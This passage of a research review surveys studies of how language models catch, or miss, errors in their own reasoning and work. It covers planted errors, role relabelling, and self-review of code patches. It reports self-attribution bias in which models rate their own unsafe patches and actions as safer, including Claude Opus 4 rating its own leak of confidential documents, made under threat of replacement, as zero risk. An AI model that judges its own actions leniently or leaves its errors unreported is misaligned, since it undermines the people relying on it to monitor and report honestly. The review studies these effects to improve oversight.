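### How much the gap varies

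Tsui reports an average blind spot rate of 64.5% for the 14 models. On PRM800K-SC alone, the models corrected an average of 62% of the errors in the user's turn and 20% of those in their own. All 14 corrected fewer errors in their own turn on this dataset, with blind spot rates from 31% to 97%.

Larger models did not reliably have smaller blind spots. On the same dataset, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B both had a rate of about 75%. Qwen3-32B had a much higher rate than the smaller Qwen3-14B.

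The type of question also mattered a great deal, and its effect varied by model. Tsui reran the experiment at a temperature of 0.6 to check that the conclusions did not depend on the sampling settings. The next table gives accuracy from that rerun, after internal errors only.

| Model | Trivial questions | School problems | Real model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.6% | 24.8% | 27.2% |
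| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.5% | 42.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.2% | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| phi-4 | 79.4% | 9.3% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.0% | 9.1% | 40.0% |
| Mistral Small | 12.2% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.8% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.7% | 10.1% | 27.0% |

On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 279 of the 286 planted errors, while Qwen3-14B corrected two. The 1 + 1 example is therefore typical of some models but not of others, a difference that can't be seen in an average over all 14 models.

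Across all the models, average accuracy after internal errors fell from 51% on the trivial questions to 19% on the school problems and 22% on the real solutions. The school problems are much easier than the competition-style ones, so the difficulty of the maths cannot be the main reason. The length of the planted text may be one reason. A wrong sum is close to where the model continues, while a wrong step in a long solution may be many lines back, followed by several steps that are consistent with it.

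The first version of the benchmark had no programming, logic or common-sense tasks, which Tsui listed as future work. The latest version includes domains outside mathematics, where the blind spot rate was 62.8%, almost the same as the main average. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to arithmetic.

Two closed models had rates of 41.4% and 52.5%. Both are below the open-model average but well within the open models' range, and two models are too few to show whether closed models are generally better. All these models are from a generation that developers have since replaced. Reasoning models, which most leading developers now offer, corrected the large majority of planted errors in Tsui's tests.

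### What a correct reply to the user proves

Tsui argues that if a model gives the right answer when an error is in the user's message, missing knowledge cannot explain why it fails to correct the same error in its own turn. This argument is convincing for trivial sums such as 1 + 1.

For the longer solutions, a correct answer in the external version does not always show that the model can spot the error. A model that sees the committee problem in the user's message can ignore the attached solution, start again with three blocks, and arrive at 28,800. It would be scored as a success even if it never noticed that 5!/2 was wrong. Finding the mistake in someone else's solution is a different skill from solving the problem, and Tyen and colleagues found that models were poor at it.

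This weakens the argument only a little if the aim is to explain wrong final answers. A model that can solve the problem from scratch could, in principle, have written "Wait, let me redo this" after the faulty solution in its own turn and started over, so a lack of ability cannot explain why it didn't.

The external version gives good evidence of what the model could have worked out, but much weaker evidence of what it had already worked out when it finished its own faulty solution. In its reply to the user, the model may write several hundred tokens of new working and reach the right answer only through that working. Before then, it may not have had the answer or any indication that 7,200 was wrong.

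### Ending a turn and answering a message

Moving an error to the user's turn also changes what the model has to do next. In the internal version, the assistant's turn already contains an answer, so the model can end it there. In the external version, the user's question has no reply yet, so the model has to write something.

A model could have a high blind spot rate only because it stops more often after internal errors, even if it handles both kinds of error equally well when it continues. Suppose it continues writing after 40% of internal errors and all external ones, and reaches the right answer 90% of the time when it continues. Its accuracy is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 after internal errors and 0.9 after external ones, which gives a blind spot rate of (0.9 − 0.36) / 0.9 = 60%.

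Accuracy scores alone cannot show how much of the real gap arises in this way, but some results suggest that stopping matters for certain models. Qwen3-14B corrected 0.7% of the internal errors on trivial questions and 27% of those in the competition-style solutions. If ability were the limit, it should have corrected more of the errors on the trivial questions. A short sentence that answers a short question looks finished, and Qwen3-14B may usually have ended its turn there. Consistent with this, adding the word "Wait" after the planted text, which makes stopping there unlikely, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. But "Wait" also hints at a mistake, so it does more than keep the model writing.

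If the model misses its own errors mainly because it stops writing, making it write a little more may be enough for it to catch them. But if it treats statements as more reliable when they are labeled as its own, it may build on the error even if it writes more.

Putting the error in the user's turn could also have the opposite effect and make the blind spot look smaller. Laban and colleagues found that models often side with a user who is wrong. A model that does this might accept the user's 7,200, which would lower its accuracy on external errors. Such deference could partly explain Llama 3.3 70B's low score on the user's errors, though the figures do not show whether it does. The user's turn can itself affect whether a model catches an error, so the same text in a tool's output might give a different result.

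Tsui's claim is limited to conversational role and does not extend to authorship. The behavioural comparison is not enough to support even this claim, because the results would look much the same if position alone caused the difference. Tsui finds some further support by intervening on the models' internal activity. A behavioural test would have to change the role label and keep everything else fixed, including whether the model is starting a new reply.

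### Planted errors and the model's own

The errors in the benchmark differ in how realistic they are. Few of the 14 models would write that 1 + 1 is 3. The mistakes in the school problems are more natural, but a language model produced them on instruction. Those in PRM800K-SC are real mistakes by a language model, though not by the models tested.

Planting the same errors for every model makes their scores comparable, but it also changes which errors the test covers. A planted error is often in a problem that the model can solve. The model's own errors occur in problems it has just failed to solve, many of which it will be unable to solve however they are presented.

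Tsui therefore also took wrong answers that models had produced themselves and presented them as external errors. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, whereas the 14 models in the main experiment corrected an average of 62% of the PRM800K-SC errors in the user's turn. These results do not come from a matched experiment, but the difference is so large that the choice of errors must account for much of it.

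The blind spot rate is not useful for these natural errors. The test includes only errors that the model left uncorrected, so the rate would be 100% for any model that corrected even one of them in the user's turn. The share corrected externally is the informative number, because it measures how often a model can correct its own uncorrected errors when they seem to come from a user.

The range of 4.3% to 10.8% is a lower bound on the share of its uncorrected errors that a model is able to correct. Each success shows that the model could produce the right answer, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it couldn't. The model may have deferred to the user or needed an explicit request to check the solution, and it might have succeeded with a different prompt or another attempt.

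The true share could therefore be higher, though probably not much higher. The average accuracy on PRM800K-SC is 62%. If moving an error to the user's turn brings out only that fraction of the corrections a model can make, dividing by 0.62 would raise the range to between 7% and 17%. Even this is probably too high, because some of the failures on PRM800K-SC must have occurred because the problems were too hard. Most of the natural errors would still seem to come from a lack of ability.

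Some of the corrections could be lucky second attempts, however, so the figure is not a lower bound on how often models recognise their errors. Asking the model the same questions again without the wrong answers would show how many corrections were lucky. If it got just as many right that way, presenting the error in the user's turn would have added nothing.

The 64.5% figure compares two accuracies on errors that someone chose and planted, in models that could not reason before replying, so it is not a rate of failure in ordinary use. It does not account for how often a model makes errors, or how many of its real errors it could correct under any conditions.

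Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and leaves 100 wrong answers uncorrected. If it behaved like the models in the natural-error test, it would correct between 4 and 11 of those answers when they were presented in the user's turn. Someone who applied the 64.5% figure directly would expect it to correct about 65.

Even the larger gain would disappear if the model also changed 11 of its 900 right answers to wrong ones. The benchmark cannot measure how likely that is, because every item contains an error.

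## Moving a claim out of the model's own reasoning

In Tsui's comparison, a model could stop after an error in its own turn but had to reply when the error was in the user's message. Chen, Su and Chiang (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed this difference by ending every version of their test with the same request to check the reasoning. They worked with agents, models that carry out a task over several turns and write their intermediate reasoning in marked "thought" blocks.

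### One false claim, five presentations

Suppose a problem involves 5 × 16, which is 80. In the baseline, Chen and colleagues insert a thought block claiming "5 × 16 = 96" into the model's turn. They then ask the model to audit its reasoning, name and correct any intermediate result that looks wrong, and give the final answer.

In the other four conditions, the false claim stays in the thought block, and an identical copy appears in a new message before the request. The new message is either a user message that starts with "Wait,", a user message containing only the claim, a tool result that appears to come from a calculator, or a system message with the claim inside "memory" tags, as if the agent had stored it earlier. Chen and colleagues call this role relabelling, although the original claim keeps its label and only the copy has a new one.

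The tasks were school maths problems, logic puzzles about the order of five things, and similar puzzles in multiple-choice form. The researchers planted a false claim, let the model continue for two turns, and kept only the tasks on which it failed to correct the claim. Each combination of model and task type had 30 tasks, or somewhat fewer for some closed models. With 30 tasks, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

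This selection means that the results cannot show how often models miss errors in ordinary use, and that some tasks would have gone better on a second attempt by luck alone. Luck doesn't make the comparison unfair, though, because the baseline was also a second attempt at the same tasks.

Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, read each reply and judged whether it explicitly identified the planted claim as wrong. Under this strict standard, a reply that works out 5 × 16 = 80 and reaches the right final answer still fails if it doesn't mention the 96.

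### How much the copy helped

The table gives the baseline score in 11 of the 13 settings and the gain in percentage points from each of three kinds of copy. These results use the user message without "Wait,".

| Model and task | Baseline | User message | Tool result | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | +60 | +3 | +87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | +93 | +27 | +77 |
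| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | +27 | +27 | +53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, logic | 0% | +80 | +57 | +63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, maths | 30% | +67 | 0 | +67 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | +50 | +47 | +43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | +40 | +37 | +40 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), maths | 53% | −3 | 0 | +30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 67% | +7 | +17 | +13 |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), maths | 77% | +17 | +3 | +17 |
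| Gemini 2.5 Flash, maths | 97% | −3 | 0 | −13 |

On maths, the memory block raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 0 to 86.7% (26 of the 30 tasks) and Qwen2.5-72B's from 16.7% to 70%. In ten of the 13 settings, at least one kind of copy beat the baseline at *p* < 0.01. Adding "Wait," to the user message made little difference or lowered the score.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear gain in the last three rows to high baselines, which left little room for improvement. This is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only one task left to gain. It is less convincing for the multiple-choice puzzles, where a third of the tasks were left to gain and the best copy recovered half of them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, named and rejected the false claim in all 57 of its trials, including those without a copy. Qwen3-30B also reasons at length before it answers, but it gained 30 points from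 the memory block.

A role is available only if the model's chat template supports it. Gemma's template has no system or tool role, so the software turned the system message into a user message and dropped the tool message. The memory block and the user message then had the same score, and the "tool" score equalled the baseline because the model never saw the copy. Llama's template did include the tool message, so a dropped message doesn't explain its gain of only 3 points on maths.

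### Repetition, brackets and the word "memory"

Copying the claim also repeats it right before the request, and either the repetition or the position might draw the model's attention. To test this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in another thought block instead of a memory block. Qwen2.5-72B then rejected the claim in 7 of 30 maths tasks, compared with 5 at baseline and 21 with the memory block. The 6.7-point gain over baseline is small enough to be due to chance, so repetition and position explain little of the effect.

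They then built a ladder of wrappers, from plain punctuation to a labelled role, for the same model and tasks:

| Wrapper around the copy | Claim rejected |
|---|---|
| No copy | 16.7% |
| Square brackets | 33.3% |
| The prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| A meaningless tag | 40.0% |
| "Memory" tags in a system message | 70.0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute 17 to 23 points to any boundary around the claim and a further 30 points to the role label. But the last step of the ladder adds the word "memory" as well as the system role. When they kept the system role and replaced "memory" with the made-up word "xqzy", the score fell to 30%, no better than with square brackets. The score was 63.3% with "retrieved" and 50% with "note".

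For Qwen2.5-72B on maths, the system role seems to add nothing by itself, and most of the last 30 points come from the wording of the tag. This weakens the paper's main claim that the chat-template role is what matters. But a plain user message, which has no suggestive tag, still took Llama from 0 to 93% on the logic puzzles. The role may matter more there, but Chen and colleagues tested the made-up word on only one model and one kind of task.

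Other experiments also show that a label's wording can matter without any change of role. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted a supplied assertion 74.8% of the time when it was labelled "Instruction:" and 5.4% when it was labelled "Example:". The effect was much weaker on school maths. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) compared real roles with text labels in conflicts between instructions. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's instruction placed first was followed less often as a real system message than as labelled text in a user message. But using the real role also changed the instruction's position relative to the tool definitions, so the comparison could not separate the effect of role from that of position.

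The small differences on the ladder mean little, because the result can evidently shift by four tasks with no change in the conditions. When Chen and colleagues later reran the baseline for another comparison, at zero temperature and on the same 30 tasks, the result was 30% instead of 16.7%.

The size of the main gain also depends on the wording of the request. Across five versions, the memory block raised Qwen2.5-72B's score by 53, 7, 40, 27 and 30 points, an average of 31. The headline result uses the version with the largest gain. The version with the smallest gain included an instruction to point out any wrong value "by name". Chen and colleagues argue that this wording had some of the same effect as the copy, and the baseline did rise to 33%. But the score with the memory block also fell, from 70% to 40%, which their argument does not explain.

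### Addressability

A copy of the claim outside the thought block might work only by prompting the model to check, in which case a stronger warning should work without the copy. Chen and colleagues left the claim in the thought block and tried three such warnings on Qwen2.5-72B. The model scored 3.3% when told that earlier thoughts might contain errors, 0% when told that intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, and 23.3% when asked to restate its intermediate results and then verify them. In each case, it tended to redo the calculation correctly without mentioning the false claim.

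Three published methods of self-correction did little better on the open models. In one of them, Chain-of-Verification, the model plans questions about its work and answers each separately. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's score from 30% to 10%, while the memory block raised it to 80%. On GPT-4o, however, a method called Self-Refine reached 63%, against 72% for the memory block, a difference of only one or two replies with about 18 tasks in each condition.

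Chen and colleagues explain these results by what they call addressability. On this account, the model can check the claim but has no practised way to single out a passage in its own reasoning and reject it. When asked to audit its reasoning, it starts the calculation again. But it can reply to a claim in a separate message, for instance by writing that the memory is incorrect and explaining why.

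The gains from simple brackets fit this account. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) also fits it. The paper found that models were better at locating the first error in their reasoning when the reasoning was divided into distinct steps, though it used a consensus of language models as the reference for where the error was. Evidence from inside the network is missing. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen's final-layer activity, but it predicted corrections no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

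Part of the effect may simply come from the experimenter's choice of which claim to copy, since it is always the wrong one. Tyen and colleagues had found that models struggle mainly to locate errors, and the copy shows them where the error is. The repeated thought block also singled out the claim, with little effect, but a model could easily take that for ordinary restatement. A claim that arrives alone in a new message, just before a request to find mistakes, is a much stronger hint.

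Chen and colleagues did not also copy correct claims, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. They argue that false rejections are unlikely because models rarely adopt a false claim from outside, but a model that rejected every claim would not adopt false ones either. They acknowledge that a working system would first need some other way to find suspect claims.

Pointing to an error may also do little for an agent that has to repair it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted 12 models just after an agent had made a mistake, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. In one environment, the models corrected the error without help in 10 of 228 runs where a fix was known. Telling them that an error had occurred, or which action was wrong, changed almost nothing, but giving them a repair plan raised the number to 70. In customer-service tasks, however,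 the newest model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 24% of errors without help and 37% when told which action was wrong. These results do not contradict Chen and colleagues, because undoing an action takes more than rejecting a sum, but they suggest that making an error easy to refer to will often not be enough for an agent to repair it.

### Right answers with the error left standing

Chen and colleagues also scored two models' final answers on the maths tasks, and the results change how the strict score should be interpreted.

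| Model and condition | Claim rejected | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, baseline | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, memory block | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, baseline | 0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, user message | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, tool result | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, memory block | 86.7% | 56.7% |

At baseline, Llama never rejected the false claim, yet it answered 21 of the 30 problems correctly. Chen and colleagues call this silent re-derivation, in which the model works out the right value again and uses it but leaves the wrong one in its reasoning without comment. Llama did this most often with the tool result, where its accuracy was highest and it almost never mentioned the error.

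Rejecting the claim did not guarantee a right answer. With the memory block, Llama rejected it in 26 tasks but answered only 17 correctly, so it rejected the claim and still got the problem wrong in at least nine. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes replaces the rejected value with another wrong one. No copy's final accuracy differed from the baseline's by a statistically significant amount, but 30 tasks are too few to rule out a large drop. The 95% interval for Llama's change in accuracy with the memory block runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7.

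Judged by the final answer, which is what most users care about, these models had usually recovered from the error before anyone showed them a copy. Relabelling mainly changed whether they reported the error. That helps if someone reads the reasoning to find mistakes, or if another program uses its intermediate results. The experiment found no reliable benefit for someone who sees only the final answer.

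The strict score is also not comparable with the 64.5% blind spot that Tsui measured, because Tsui's scoring gives credit for silent corrections.

Other studies confirm that models often recover silently from planted errors, though the rate varies widely. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B and had the model continue from there. On school maths problems, it reached the right answer without comment in 94.5% of cases and openly corrected the error in 1.6%. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors near the start of solutions to school maths problems. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B then gave the right answer just over 40% of the time, compared with about 95% without the error. The larger Gemma 2 27B did so 12% of the time. The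 type and position of the error probably account for much of this variation, so none of these figures is a general recovery rate.

Reasoning models can also give a right answer after wrong working. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors in the working of three DeepSeek-R1 models on school maths. In 55% to 78% of cases, the working ended with the wrong result but the answer after it was right. The models explicitly corrected the error in under 6% of cases. Such recoveries were much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. The paper's figures imply that only 7% to 11% of the problems with wrong working then ended in a right answer.

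Explicit correction is also harder to score than a final answer. Jia and Mu had a model classify the same 15,336 right-answer continuations under four sets of instructions. The share it classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, while the number of wrong answers stayed the same. Chen and colleagues checked their scores with a second judge model, which agreed with the first on 92.5% of 200 replies, but both judges used the same instructions, and different ones might have changed the absolute scores a lot. The comparison between conditions is probably more reliable, since one judge scored them all.

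A final-answer score also hides errors in the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that contained an error but ended correctly. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two. In the rest, it was, for example, in a side remark or an abandoned line of thought, or was too small to affect the conclusion. An unflagged error is often harmless in a maths solution, but less so when the model has acted on it. In one of the environments that Dokme and colleagues used, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. With a repair plan, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of customer-service runs but corrected it in none.

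### False claims from outside

Chen and colleagues also report the reverse asymmetry, in which models adopted a planted false claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in their own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. The two figures seem to measure different things. The 83% matches the share of Qwen2.5-72B's baseline replies that did not explicitly reject the claim, and most of those replies still gave the right final answer. The 3.3% is the share of final answers that repeated the false claim.

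The low rate from outside also depends on the model being willing and able to check. When Qwen2.5-72B was told to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose to 70%. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 made-up colour codes that it could not verify. It adopted false codes from tool results in 29% to 95% of trials, depending on the set-up, but never from an earlier statement labelled as its own. In a separate run where it could look up the right code, it always did and adopted no false ones.

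## Reviewing finished work in the same conversation and in a fresh one

When a coding agent finishes a change, developers often ask the same model whether to accept it. Asking in the same conversation takes little extra computation, because the software can reuse the model's earlier processing of the history. They can also open a new conversation that contains only the finished work and a request to review it.

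Reviewing the work in a fresh conversation changes more than Chen and colleagues did when they copied a single false claim into a new message. It also removes the history, and nothing in the new conversation points the reviewer to a particular line.

### One patch, rated in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and actions taken on a computer. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it.

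The experiment used three formats. In the baseline, the user presented a proposed patch (a change to a program's code) in a new conversation and asked the model to rate its correctness from 1 to 10. In the previous-turn format, the patch was in the assistant's last message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the user asked the model to write a patch and rate it in the same reply.

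The patches were for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a weaker model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. Each model wrote its patches in a single attempt. For the previous-turn format, the researchers inserted the model's own finished patch as a prefill, without the reasoning that had led to it, so the "same conversation" was partly a reconstruction.

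AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply that produced it. This means GPT-5 ranked about one pair in 100 the wrong way round in the fresh conversation, compared with eight and 11 in the other two settings.

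### Leniency and lost discrimination

A reviewer that misses more bad patches may be approving all patches more readily, or it may have become worse at telling good ones from bad, and these problems need different remedies.

Suppose a model reviews 100 bad patches and 100 good ones in fresh conversations, and flags 90 of the bad and 10 of the good. It then reviews the same patches in the conversations where it wrote them. If it now flags 60 bad patches and one good one, it has become more lenient, because it flags fewer patches of both kinds. If it flags 60 bad patches and still flags 10 good ones, it has become worse at telling bad patches from good ones, because it misses 30 more bad patches and raises just as many false alarms.

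Signal detection theory puts numbers on this difference. It treats the reviewer as giving each patch a suspicion score and flagging every patch above some threshold. If the scores of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two curves in standard deviations is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of bad patches flagged, *F* is the share of good patches flagged, and *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. AUROC is then Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ does the reverse of *z*.

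| Bad patches flagged | Good patches flagged | *d′* | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 1 | 2.58 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 10 | 1.53 | 0.86 |

The change from flagging 90 bad patches and 10 good ones to flagging 60 and 1 is almost entirely due to leniency, and a developer could reverse it by lowering the threshold for a flag. Adjusting the threshold can't undo a change to 60 and 10, because the reviewer would have to flag about 40 good patches to catch 90 bad ones again.

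AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the fall from 0.99 to 0.89 means the model became worse at telling working patches from failing ones. This happened because its ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones when the conversation implied that the model had written the patch.

Some of this could still be leniency, because the rating scale has a maximum. If working patches already score 9 or 10, a general rise in ratings would mostly raise the scores of failing patches, so the two groups would overlap more. Either way, the ratings are less useful to a developer for telling working patches from failing ones, though asking for ratings on a finer scale might help somewhat.

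The most striking safety results do not separate the two problems. In one test, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments, disguised as notes from the maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices such as insecure shell commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, then asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own. Pure leniency could explain this result, because every patch was unsafe and the test therefore doesn't show whether approval of safe patches would rise too.

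In another test, models handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 when the disclosure was its own action. Large swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. The average shift was smaller than in these extreme individual cases.

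Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In some cases, the bias weakened with longer reasoning, which they suggest may be because the added text made the conversation as a whole less like the model's original output. This test covered one model and one task.

### Why tests on other models' work miss the bias

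To test whether a model can review its own code, developers usually assemble a fixed set of patches, often written by people or other models, with known results. They can imitate self-review by putting each patch in the assistant's turn and asking the model to rate it.

Khullar and colleagues found that testing a model on another model's work can give false reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 with an AUROC of 0.99, even when the patch was in the assistant's turn. A developer who saw this figure would expect self-review to work almost perfectly, and might set a threshold that lets many failing patches through when the model reviews its own patches.

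GPT-5 wrote the patches in both tests and only the rater changed, so Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be better at judging such code. An experiment in which the models rated one another's patches as well as their own provides stronger evidence. Ratings rose most from the fresh format to the self-attributing ones when a model rated its own patches, and often rose little or not at all when it rated another model's. The wording was the same whoever had written the patch, which also counts against the idea that the follow-up question simply invites higher ratings.

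An off-policy test can even produce the opposite result. Khullar and colleagues had the ten models rate the harmfulness of the same essays, presented either neutrally or as the model's own. Seven of the ten judged the essays more harshly when told they had written them. Average shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that most models judge their own work too harshly.

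The bias can remain even when the text comes from elsewhere. In 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings, models rated some risks lower when an action was presented as their own, even though none of the actions came from the model being tested.

Khullar and colleagues suspect that models somehow recognise their own writing. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that a model predicts its own text with unusual confidence, but neither study shows that this recognition causes the higher ratings. Telling the model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10.

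These results also suggest that self-attribution bias and Tsui's blind spot are at least partly different effects. Tsui's planted errors were all off-policy, yet the models still corrected far fewer of them when the errors appeared in their own turn. However, Khullar and colleagues always asked the models to check the work, which Tsui never did. An explicit request may remove most of the effect of the assistant label and leave a smaller effect that depends on who actually wrote the text. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation is only plausible.

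### Cross-Context Review and its revision

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) asked the reviewer to list errors instead of giving a score. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: 10 Python programs, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in total. For example, a program that counted business days treated Saturday as a working day, and a script credited a technical standard to the wrong company.

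The same model reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that matched a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the review found). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. The table includes Song's later corrections.

| Review | What the reviewer was meant to see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
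|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | Conversation and finished work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | Original request and finished work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | Conversation, first review and finished work | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper gave the single same-session review an F1 of 24.6% and reported that the fresh review was significantly better than all three alternatives. It concluded that separating the contexts caused the improvement. The revised version withdraws the claims about the single same-session review and about the fresh review with the original request, because both depended on one run.

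The result did not hold in every run. The fresh review scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%, and the single same-session review scored 25.7%, 28.6% and 19.4%, so the same-session review did better in the second run. Song tested for significance only on the first run.

Song then excluded the third same-session run, which scored 19.4%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) attributes the exclusion to an audit of the data, which found that 92% of that run's error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song could not confirm that the descriptions were real model output. Without that run, the difference between the fresh review and the single same-session review is 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26).

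Starting a new session also doesn't seem to be enough to improve a review. If it were, both fresh conditions should have scored higher than the single same-session review, but one scored slightly higher and the other scored 3.3 points lower.

The only part of the original claim that remains is that a fresh review scores higher than a second review in the same session, 28.6% to 21.7%. The wording of the second request weakens even this, because the model was told that it might have missed something and asked to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. A model that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already found and look harder for new ones. If the score covers only the errors listed in the second review, as its lower recall suggests, the instruction would lower recall and precision even in a fresh conversation.

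There is also evidence that repeating a review does harm even when the rounds share no context. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) added further rounds to a fresh review. A single review scored 37.6%, while a second review with no earlier context scored 26.3%, the lowest of all the variants. The extra rounds found more of the errors but produced 62% more false positives. The single-review score is close to the best of the three fresh runs in the original experiment and far above the other two, so the true drop from adding a round may be smaller.

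### How the experiment simulated the same session

Despite its name, Song's comparison also did not test a review in the original session. All the reviews ran through a tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that starts a separate session with an empty context for each task, so the experiment had to imitate a same-session review by supplying the earlier conversation again.

According to the prompts Song later published, the same-session reviewer should have received the conversation in which the model produced the work, followed by a user message containing the finished work and a request to check it. The fresh reviewer should have received only that message. The faulty text was therefore in the user's turn in both conditions, so the comparison did not vary the label.

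The model had also planted these errors on instruction in separate sessions, rather than making them in the conversation it was shown. If that conversation contained the original work, the reviewer could compare the faulty version with one that lacked the planted errors, which would make the task easier.

It is unknown whether the sessions followed this plan, because Song did not record the prompts they received and kept no raw output from any of the four conditions. Many of the fresh reviews were in English, while the same-session reviews were mostly in Korean. Song's scoring program looked for words from Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

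At best, then, the experiment tests whether having the earlier conversation in context makes a model worse at finding errors in text that a user supplies. It seems to make little difference. The fresh and same-session reviews found largely the same errors. Song measured the overlap between pairs of reviews by dividing the number of errors that both found by the number that at least one found. The overlap was 59.9% between a fresh and a same-session review, compared with 52.2% between two fresh ones.

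Changing the reviewer's model had more effect on which errors it found. The overlap between Claude's fresh reviews and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 46.1%. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. GPT-5.4 may simply be better at reviewing this material, since two of its reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

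### Accepting a correction that works

A model that rates its own work too highly might also resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using corrections that a program had shown to work.

Guey and Bougault took prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. A model wrote a draft, and the official checker found at least one instruction that the draft broke. They then generated small edits and kept one that repaired a broken instruction without breaking any other.

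The model that wrote the draft judged this edit in the same conversation. A model from another family judged it in a new conversation, which presented the text neutrally as a draft. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit. Each model judged the edit three times.

The gap was defined as the author's rejection rate minus the fresh model's, so a positive gap would mean that authors resist corrections to their own work. Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%, a gap of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). In an earlier pilot with 27 drafts, authors and fresh models both accepted 84% of the edits.

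The main difficulty with this comparison is that the fresh reviewer was a different model, and the models differed greatly in how strict they were.

| Author | Drafts | Rejected by author | Rejected by fresh model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
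| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |

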